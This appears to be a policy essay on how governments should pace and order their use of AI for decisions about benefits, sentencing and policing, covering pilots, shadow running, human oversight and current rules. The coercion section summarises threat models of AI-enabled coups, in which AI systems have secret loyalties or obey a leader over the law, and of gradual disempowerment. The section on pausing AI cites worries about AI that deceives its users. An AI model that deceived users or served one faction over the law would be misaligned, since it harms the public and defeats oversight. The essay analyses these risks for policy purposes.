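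The record would have to cover about 120 fast launches and 120 slow ones to detect a fall in the chance of withdrawal from 30 to 15 percent. Even then, slow launches could look worse than they are, because offices may go slowly with the systems they expect to cause trouble. A government could avoid this by randomly choosing which local offices expand the same system every three months and which every year, and surveying residents before and after. Withdrawals of a single national system would still be too rare to compare, but the surveys and complaints would show whether pace affects trust.

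Until such data exist, an office can compare its break-even point with a range of estimates. Suppose its advisers think that staging would lower the chance of a ten-year withdrawal by between 5 and 25 points. The four-year plan breaks even at 15 points, so it might do more harm than good. A plan with four steps three months apart breaks even at 3.8 points, so it would be worthwhile even at the bottom of the range, provided the advisers' estimate still applies at that pace.

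## Which methods of slow introduction achieve something?

A slow introduction is worthwhile only if the office uses the time to learn where the system goes wrong, obtain authority to use it, or get better at correcting the system's mistakes. Some cheap methods achieve a lot within weeks, while requiring an official to approve every decision often achieves less than people assume.

### Finding the errors

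In shadow running, the system decides real claims while officials decide the same claims as usual, and only the officials' decisions take effect. The office can then find out which is more accurate by checking only the claims on which they disagree.

In the invented benefits office, the system corrected 8,000 of the officials' errors a year, repeated 4,000 and introduced 3,000 new ones. A shadow run of 2,000 claims, about a week's work, would produce about 220 disagreements. The system would be right in about 160 and the officials in about 60, too large a difference to be chance. If reviewers settled these claims before the letters went out, only the 80 or so errors that both made would remain. Using the system alone that week would leave about 140, so a reviewed shadow run harms claimants less than an immediate launch. The review would take about 220 hours if each disputed claim took an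 hour.

The office should also check a sample of the claims on which the system and the officials agree, because both can be wrong about the same claim. The office can keep the correctly decided claims and test each new version of the system on them. Adler, Antoine and Varshney, in *A Line in the Sand*, recommend such "golden datasets" for AI in criminal justice.

Shadow running can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one claim in 1,000 has about a one-in-seven chance of not appearing among 2,000 claims. Shadow running also cannot show how officials will use the system's advice, whether claimants will change what they write, or how many will appeal.

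To learn those things, the office has to use the system on real claims and compare the results with those of similar claims decided without it. If it has 20 local branches, it could draw lots to decide which start first. A lottery adds almost no work, because an office that cannot launch everywhere at once has to choose some order anyway. If managers chose the order, they might start with the best-run branches and credit the system with results that came from good staff.

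Green would also require experiments before any real use, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will use the system. These experiments are quick and put no claimant at risk, but people may behave differently at work, so Green would have agencies keep monitoring how officials use the system after launch.

### Obtaining authority

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many American state leaders plan how to use AI before deciding whether to use it. Requiring public approval before use, as Green proposes, would address this. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments must report on a technology's uses and effects, and the elected council votes on it after a public meeting. An office can seek such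 a vote while it runs the system in shadow, so getting approval need not add much delay.

Citizen panels can help with the value judgements behind the vote. In 2019, two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members, heard evidence on whether AI should have to explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. They mostly put accuracy first in health care, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. A benefits office could ask a panel how much worse it is to refuse an entitled family than to pay an unentitled one. Panel members are not elected, so their advice doesn't authorise anything by itself. It also has little effect if officials can ignore it, as Amsterdam's did, without answering publicly.

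Another method is to let claimants opt in. This respects people who distrust machines, but consent means little if the alternative is a 40-day wait. The error rate among volunteers can also differ from the rate among all claimants. The office's system got 5 percent of employees' claims wrong and 25 percent of self-employed people's. If 98 percent of the volunteers were employees, the office would measure an error rate of 5.4 percent, although the rate for all claimants is 7 percent. It could correct for this only if it recorded which group each volunteer belonged to.

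When a system has an expiry date, as Stockholm's trial did, its supporters have to persuade the legislature to keep it, using evidence from real use. Normally, opponents have to persuade the legislature to stop it. But a good system may lapse because the legislature is busy. In the invented office this would cause more than 400 avoidable errors a month, so the law should allow one short extension.

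### Correcting mistakes

An office can let the system approve claims but not refuse them, and have officials decide the rest. Canada handles some visitor visas in a similar way. Suppose that every error is a wrong refusal and that 60,000 of the 100,000 claims come from entitled families. The system approves 53,000 claims and passes on the other 47,000, including 7,000 from entitled families. Officials approve 3,000 of those 7,000 and wrongly refuse the 4,000 that both they and the system get wrong. The office makes 4,000 errors, compared with 7,000 if the system decided alone and 12,000 if officials did. Officials also handle 47,000 claims instead of 100,000.

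The benefit shrinks if officials assume any claim the system refers to them is bad. If that led them to refuse 1,000 more of the entitled families, the office would make 5,000 errors, still fewer than the system would make alone. But this method catches no wrong approvals, and applicants may learn which wording gets a claim approved, so the office should audit a random sample of approvals.

A more common method is to let people appeal an automated refusal to an official. Green found this right in 12 laws and bills, but objects that people must seek help themselves after the harm has begun, and that many do not know how. An appeal also corrects little if the official sees only the information the software used, as happened in South Africa when the government did not let applicants submit new evidence.

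An office can check a random sample of refusals to find some of the errors that families would never have appealed. If the system refused 47,000 claims, 7,000 of them wrongly, a sample of 500 refusals would include about 75 wrong ones, whether or not the families appealed.

### Does human oversight work?

Governments often reassure the public by keeping an official in charge of each decision. Green reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made by software alone, 14 emphasised officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green's case against relying on these policies has four steps:

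1. Oversight protects people only if officials can tell good advice from bad, and most studies find that they cannot do this reliably.
2. The task is harder than the officials' old job. Governments adopt a system because it outperforms officials, and then ask the same officials to catch its mistakes.
3. An official's involvement still reassures legislators and the public, so they accept systems that they would otherwise reject.
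4. When a system fails, managers and suppliers can blame the official, who had no say in choosing or designing it.

Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consider a commercial score called COMPAS when sentencing. Judges had to use their own discretion and receive a warning about the score's possible flaws. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to.

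Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers had made mistakes, but the chief had chosen to let them use the system.

There are good replies to Green. Oversight sometimes works, and Green acknowledges that it did in Allegheny County, where staff had information about each family that the score did not reflect. Also, much of the evidence against oversight concerns predictions, which are harder to check than the figures on a pay slip. This is a reason to test oversight in each setting. Green would allow that, but puts the burden of proof on the agency.

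An agency must prove that officials using software do better than officials alone, but nobody requires it to prove that its officials are good enough to continue without software. Green notes that a government can reject an algorithm and reform in other ways, but claimants benefit only if it carries out those reforms.

People may also want an official involved so that someone can listen to them and answer for the decision. These are good reasons to involve an official even if it doesn't reduce errors, but an official who has two minutes to approve a file can't listen to the person affected or answer for the decision.

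If a decision needs little discretion and tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would have software make the decision mostly or entirely alone, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

### How current laws set the pace

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who receives public benefits. Suppliers must manage risks, keep records and design their systems so that people can oversee them, and the public bodies that use the systems also have duties. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in education and law enforcement.

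This postpones only the safeguards. Until December 2027, a benefits office can use a high-risk system without meeting these duties, although data protection law and national rules still apply.

US federal rules give agencies a stronger reason to act. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI or stop using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, even if an official oversees the decision. AI used to decide benefits, bail and immigration cases is presumed to be high-impact. An agency must test the system in advance, have someone outside the development team review it, monitor it and offer a human review. It must also document the effects of not using AI, so it has to consider the harm from delay.

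When the deadline passed on 3 April 2026, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared the agencies' responses. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the required practices for 90 systems, and retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. But the Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them, and the departments of Justice and Homeland Security published no update. The deadline led to some real checks, but it also gave agencies a reason to relabel systems.

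The phrase "principal basis" leaves room for agencies to avoid the safeguards by calling their software "support", which is close to the loophole that Green describes. The rules presume that screening job applicants is high-impact, but in August 2026 the government's personnel agency advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably is not, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

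The Government of Canada sets stricter requirements for automated decision systems that could do more harm. The table shows the main requirements in the April 2023 version of its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Expected impact | Who may make the final decision | Outside review | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Software | None | None |
| II | Moderate | Software | One expert | None |
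| III | High | An official | One expert | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high | An official | Two experts | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

Departments determine a system's level by answering a questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it. A department that scores at least 80 percent on those measures has its risk score cut by 15 percent. For example, a system that scores 90 points for risk, or 53 percent, is at level III. The cut would lower its score to 45 percent, or level II, where an official does not have to make the final decision. Departments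 are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a system can look safer because its department does not know about a risk.

The directive also has gaps. It does not cover the tax agency, or software that applies straightforward legal criteria without replacing judgement. An income check might count as such software, but Robodebt was also a calculation, and it failed because of its formula.

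Canada also publishes a register of government AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) argues that the register presents AI as reliable tools instead of decisions that people can dispute, and so risks giving "visibility without contestability". A register can help journalists and auditors find a system. But delaying a launch only to prepare a register entry would not help an office learn about its errors or become better at correcting them.

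### Pausing AI that affects liberty

In 2025 the Center for Justice Innovation, an American non-profit, called for a moratorium on AI in criminal justice wherever it would affect people's liberty or create a substantial risk of harm. Adler and colleagues, who wrote the proposal, argue that people in custody are especially vulnerable and that developers still struggle to control AI that makes things up or deceives its users. A pause would give time to assess AI's effects and consider whether to use it for these decisions at all. The proposal would still allow uses such as summarising case notes and finding services for people awaiting trial.

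It does not specify who would carry out the assessment, what result would end the pause, or when. Its supporters might disagree about what should end it. Some want evidence that AI is safe and accurate enough. Others, including one of the experts it quotes, think that a system that deprives people of liberty should not use AI to do so, and no test result would answer that objection. Without an end condition, a pause that some supporters consider temporary could become a permanent ban that no legislature has debated.

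Like India's proposed ban on risk scores, the pause would probably do little harm unless a much better system appeared.

A legislature that wanted a temporary pause could fund a named body to run systems on the cases judges are deciding, without letting the outputs affect the decisions. This would fit the proposal, which recommends simulation and objects to uses that affect people. But these tests could not show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so for bail the researchers would also have to compare strict and lenient judges, as in the New York study. The law could require the body to report within two years on whether the system outperformed judges by a stated margin and for which groups. The legislature would then have to vote whether to lift the pause, extend it or make it permanent.

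### When a pilot stops being a safeguard

A pilot protects people only if someone decides at the end whether to expand the system or drop it. Suppose the benefits office tries its system on 5 percent of claims and keeps renewing the trial. If the system is good, the other 95 percent of claims contain 4,750 avoidable errors a year. If it is bad, the same small group of claimants keeps suffering its mistakes.

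Rules can encourage shadow running, in which an agency tests a system without using its output in real decisions. The US requirements for high-impact AI exempt pilots of limited scale and duration but set no maximum length, so an agency can avoid the requirements by continuing to call its system a pilot. By contrast, Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to any pilot whose output contributes to decisions about real people, and exempts tests that affect nobody. Agencies can therefore still do shadow running easily, but a live pilot has to meet the same standards as a full launch.

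A pilot can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If the office adds one of its 20 branches every three months, all of them will be using the system after five years, even if nobody approved a national launch. By then, the officials who could have gone back to handling the claims may have left. Canada's guide makes this kind of expansion harder by requiring a new assessment when a department extends a system to a different group of clients.

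The office can prevent both problems by writing down, before the pilot starts, what it will measure, what result would justify expansion, who will decide and by what date. For example, it could expand after six months if an audit found that the system wrongly refused fewer families than officials did, both overall and among the self-employed. The office should also specify what happens if nobody decides in time. Stopping a pilot on 5 percent of claims would cause about five avoidable errors a week if the system were good, which is worth accepting to make sure that someone decides.

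## In what order should governments take up far more capable AI?

A government has thousands of possible uses for AI, and the technology improves while officials choose among them. The most defensible order starts with uses whose mistakes are easy to find and undo, and ends with uses that make it easier for the state to coerce people. Governments should not put off testing AI for those last uses, because they affect people such as defendants and prisoners, whom officials' errors can hurt most.

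### Three speeds

AI companies develop new models, people and businesses start using them, and the state uses them to make decisions about people. These processes happen at different speeds, and each speed can change separately. If every company stopped training new models tomorrow, a benefits office could still spend years introducing the models that already exist.

AI has developed very fast. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading AI firms. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello.

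People's use of AI can overload an office that uses none. Suppose the benefits office refuses 40,000 claims a year and the appeals office can hear 6,000 cases a year. If 10 percent of the refused families appeal, the appeals office can easily hear all 4,000 cases. If AI makes appeals easy to write and 30 percent of the families appeal, 12,000 cases arrive and the queue grows by 6,000 a year. Some of those families were wrongly refused and should appeal, so the office cannot solve the problem by discouraging appeals.

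### The adoption gap

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government is taking up AI more slowly than private firms and that the gap will probably widen. Agencies run old computer systems, buy software through complicated procedures and struggle to hire technical staff, and their officials gain little by taking a risk on something new.

A constant delay in adopting AI can produce a growing gap in capability. Suppose the longest task that AI can complete doubles in length every six months, and an agency always uses models that are two years old. When the newest model can do 16-hour tasks, the agency's can do one-hour tasks. A year later the figures are 64 hours and 4 hours, so the gap has grown from 15 hours to 60 although the agency is still two years behind.

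A government that falls behind in adopting AI may not understand AI companies well enough to regulate them. It may also lose power to groups that use AI better, such as its own suppliers, or one department may outgrow the others. When Vaintrob wrote, the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. Pressure to automate will probably keep growing, so an agency that automates slowly now may have to do it quickly in a crisis, with little time for testing.

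The benefits office could face such a crisis if a budget cut removed 30 of its 100 officials. If each official decides 1,000 claims a year, the office could no longer decide 30,000 of its claims. If it has already run a system in shadow, it knows which claims the system handles well and can hand those over. Otherwise it has to choose between a growing queue and an untested system.

Vaintrob also warns against haste. People who control a government's AI systems could change how the systems behave or use them to access sensitive data. Agencies could give up reliability for efficiency where they should not, and other countries could see rapid adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Vaintrob therefore rejects a general choice between faster and slower adoption, and prefers measures that reduce the risks of both, such as hiring technical staff, testing models in-house and keeping qualified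 people who can step in when a system fails. Safeguards should be easy to follow, because agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis.

The claim that gradual adoption is safer than a late rush is plausible, but Vaintrob supports it with reasoning, not data. The Dutch childcare risk model ran for about five years before the scandal broke, so an early start does not help an agency that learns nothing from it. Early adoption could also weaken regulation, since an agency that cannot run its service without a company's model has a reason not to restrict that company. Vaintrob acknowledges this danger but argues that a government without its own experts is even more vulnerable to its suppliers. Politicians may also fail to regulate AI because they don't want to, which better software would not change.

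Most of Vaintrob's examples, such as finding weaknesses in computer networks, testing new AI models and forecasting supply problems, do not involve decisions about individual people. A government could adopt AI quickly for all of these tasks and still introduce it slowly for decisions to refuse food aid. For a benefits office, the argument is mainly a reason to prepare early, so that a crisis does not force it to use an untested system.

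### What US agencies are doing

US agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Of the uses with a reported status, nearly 60 percent were pilots or had not yet started. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of the total.

Brookings recommends that agencies begin with back-office systems and with services that clearly help people, such as tax services and finding the right benefit. They should avoid punitive or high-stakes uses unless there is clear evidence of a public benefit and strong protection against harm. This would build trust before the government attempts anything more controversial.

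The government does not seem to be following that order. In 2025 the Department of Justice reported 170 uses that support law enforcement and the Department of Homeland Security reported 86, while the Social Security Administration reported 17 that support services and benefits. These counts are only a rough guide because agencies report their own uses inconsistently, and one system may affect ten people while another affects ten million. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation also lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages their risks.

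The figures also support Vaintrob's concern about suppliers. Contractors helped to develop 72 percent of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details. Since 2016 the government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs, and just under 3 percent of the adverts mentioned AI. An agency with few AI experts will find it hard to test the systems it buys, however slowly it introduces them.

### The power to coerce

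People who try to seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, clerks can lose files and officials can warn the press. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power with far fewer willing people if AI did the work of these soldiers, clerks and officials. They worry about AI systems that obey a particular leader instead of the law, systems built with secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable AI.

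Robodebt shows on a small scale how automation can remove a limit on coercion. The online system sent as many notices in a week as officers had reviewed files in a year, without the government having to find fifty times as many officers willing to pursue the debts. Nobody was trying to seize power, and legal challenges eventually helped end the scheme, but a government that controlled the courts could have continued it.

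Accuracy does not protect people from this danger, because a system that identifies political opponents with fewer mistakes is more useful to a ruler who wants to jail them. Going slowly does not help much either, because a police force that replaces its officers with AI over ten years ends up with as few people in control as one that does it in two.

Officials are an imperfect safeguard, since many have carried out unlawful orders. A well-designed system could record every order and refuse unlawful ones more reliably than a frightened official. That protection lasts only while nobody can secretly change the system, so no single leader or supplier should control it. For example, a law could require a court or legislative committee to approve any change to a police system's rules and could give outside inspectors access to its records.

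*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over their governments without anyone plotting it, through steps that could each look sensible. States serve their people partly because they depend on them for taxes, work and military service. If AI does more of the work, governments may have less reason to listen to citizens, even if everyone still votes.

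The argument is theoretical, and no country has yet automated enough of its government to test it. A benefits office is a small example of how influence could disappear. A caseworker who sees a rule leave many families without food may complain to a manager, a union or a journalist. Software can apply the same rule for years without objecting. The office could replace some of this pressure by having the system report rules that regularly produce harsh results, and by publishing those reports.

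### Would slower development give governments time?

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him describing a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). He says no incident prompted it.

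The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the company's other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model to improve later models. Amodei proposes that the law require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. If companies kept to these periods throughout the coming acceleration, the AI Futures Project expects the following median delays:

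| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all office and professional work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and reached a similar result for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. All these figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, and the group stresses that its estimates are highly uncertain.

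Even if the figures are right, a few months would give governments little time. Brookings reports that an agency may need six to nine months to get approval for some surveys of its users, and that federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the financial year. A 60-day rule would therefore delay AI that can do most office work by less time than an agency might need to get approval to survey claimants about it. Governments cannot rely on slower development instead of preparing.

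Lifland, a critic of Amodei's plan, would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, since he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day period badly inadequate because the driver needs to stop the car. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies in general terms that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

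Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that an industry should not police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A company may choose a sensible pace, but the public has not authorized it to choose for everyone. A benefits office that automates claims without permission raises the same issue.

### What the public wants

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter said at the right pace and 8 percent said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said "too quickly." Another poll that month found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*).

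These polls were about AI development, so they do not show that people want a benefits office to delay using AI. Someone could want companies to train new models more slowly and still want the office to clear its backlog with today's models. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, but human control could mean anything from preventing a disaster to having an official approve every claim. A pollster could separate these views by asking the same people about each of the three speeds.

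The poll is more relevant to who should set the pace. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent of adults trusted neither, more than chose either party. Many people will therefore doubt a government's promise to introduce AI carefully, which is another reason to publish audits that outsiders can check.

### Testing an order on four uses

Four features seem most useful for deciding which uses of AI governments should adopt first: whether the state can undo a mistake, how much harm one mistake does, whether someone can check the system's answer, and how much coercive power the system gives the state. The table applies them to four uses.

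| Use | Undoing a mistake | Harm from one mistake | Checking the answer | Coercive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax help | Easy, if the agency corrects the return and waives penalties | Usually small | Mostly possible, against tax law | None |
| Benefit awards | Mostly possible, with back payments | Serious for a wrong refusal | Possible for income limits, harder for "reasonable efforts" | Little, unless the office also recovers debts |
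| Sentencing | Impossible for time already served | Very serious | Possible only in part | High |
| Policing | Rarely possible after an arrest or the use of force | From a brief stop to a death | Possible only in part, since arrests depend on where police patrol | Highest |

Tax help ranks first on every test. The taxpayer still files the return, can ignore the advice and can show the agency a mistake later. The main condition is that the agency accepts responsibility for its system's errors, because taxpayers should not pay a penalty for following official advice.

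The tests conflict for benefit awards. An auditor can check an income calculation, which favours an early start, but a wrong refusal can leave a family hungry, which favours caution. The benefits office could resolve this by letting the system approve claims first, then letting it refuse claims that fail a clear rule once audits show that it wrongly refuses fewer families than officials do. The system should start recovering past payments later still, because recovery takes money from people, and Robodebt and MiDAS did most of their harm that way.

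Sentencing comes late on every test, but some of the work around it could come earlier. A system could check whether a judge applied the right legal range or counted a previous conviction twice, and another judge can verify both in minutes. How long a sentence should be within that range is a judgement about punishment and mercy, on which reasonable people disagree, so a more capable model would not remove the difficulty.

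Governments should adopt AI last for decisions about whom the police stop, arrest or use force against. The same technology can also restrain the police, for example by searching body-camera footage for misconduct. Vaintrob similarly suggests systems that report government waste and corruption to Congress. Uses that help outsiders monitor the state can come early, even in a police department.

Governments should not add up a system's scores on the four tests, because good scores on some could hide a danger on another. A system that picked out protesters from video could do well on checking and harm, since it might identify the right people almost every time and each error might lead only to a short interview. Governments should hold back any system that gives them coercive power, whatever its other scores, until the legislature has authorised the use and someone outside the agency can inspect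 it.

The veto should depend on whether someone could turn the system against other people. France's speed cameras coerce drivers, but a fixed camera enforces one rule against everyone who passes it, and a court can check the photograph, so governments could reasonably adopt such cameras early. They should not be early adopters of a general system that follows individuals across a city, because its operator could use it for any purpose.

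Putting high-stakes decisions last has a serious drawback. If a good model could keep some people from being jailed needlessly, as the New York bail simulations suggest, they would wait longer for help than someone with a question about a tax form. The government can shorten this wait by starting all the preparation at once. Suppose tax help needs 3 months of preparation, benefit awards need 9 and a bail tool needs 30. The bail tool takes longest because researchers must compare strict and lenient judges and the legislature must pass a law. It would be ready after 42 months if the government prepared the three one after another, but after 30 if it started them together, though it would still come last.

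### When rivals and companies do not wait

While a government works carefully through this order, others may move faster. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing development because China could gain an advantage. According to the news site Semafor, Amodei argued in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

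This objection is a good argument against slowing AI development, but it has little bearing on sentencing or benefits. An American court does not become less safe or fair by waiting while another country uses AI to sentence its prisoners. Faster tax offices and courts could help a country's economy, but tax help and many tools for reducing backlogs already come early in the order. A democracy also has no reason to copy an autocracy's automated policing, since it could lose the freedoms it is competing to protect.

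Private companies are a harder problem because they deal directly with the state. If large firms use the latest AI to find ways to avoid tax while the tax agency uses ten-year-old software, the agency will collect less from them and more from people who cannot afford such help. Using AI to choose which large companies to audit is coercive, but it deserves early adoption because the companies have lawyers, a human auditor can check every finding, and waiting favours those who already have the most power. When AI flags poor families for fraud investigations, an official can also check the result, but the other two reasons don't apply.

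The conflict is sharpest in defence, intelligence and cybersecurity. A state that waits could be unable to defend itself, but hurrying could give a few people unprecedented power over everyone else. Since both are dangerous, the order of adoption cannot settle the conflict. Vaintrob's warning that other countries may respond to American adoption by racing to adopt AI themselves also applies most strongly here. A government that decides it has to move early should set up outside controls at the same time, such as more than one supplier, records that the leadership cannot erase and a legislative committee with the power to shut a system down.
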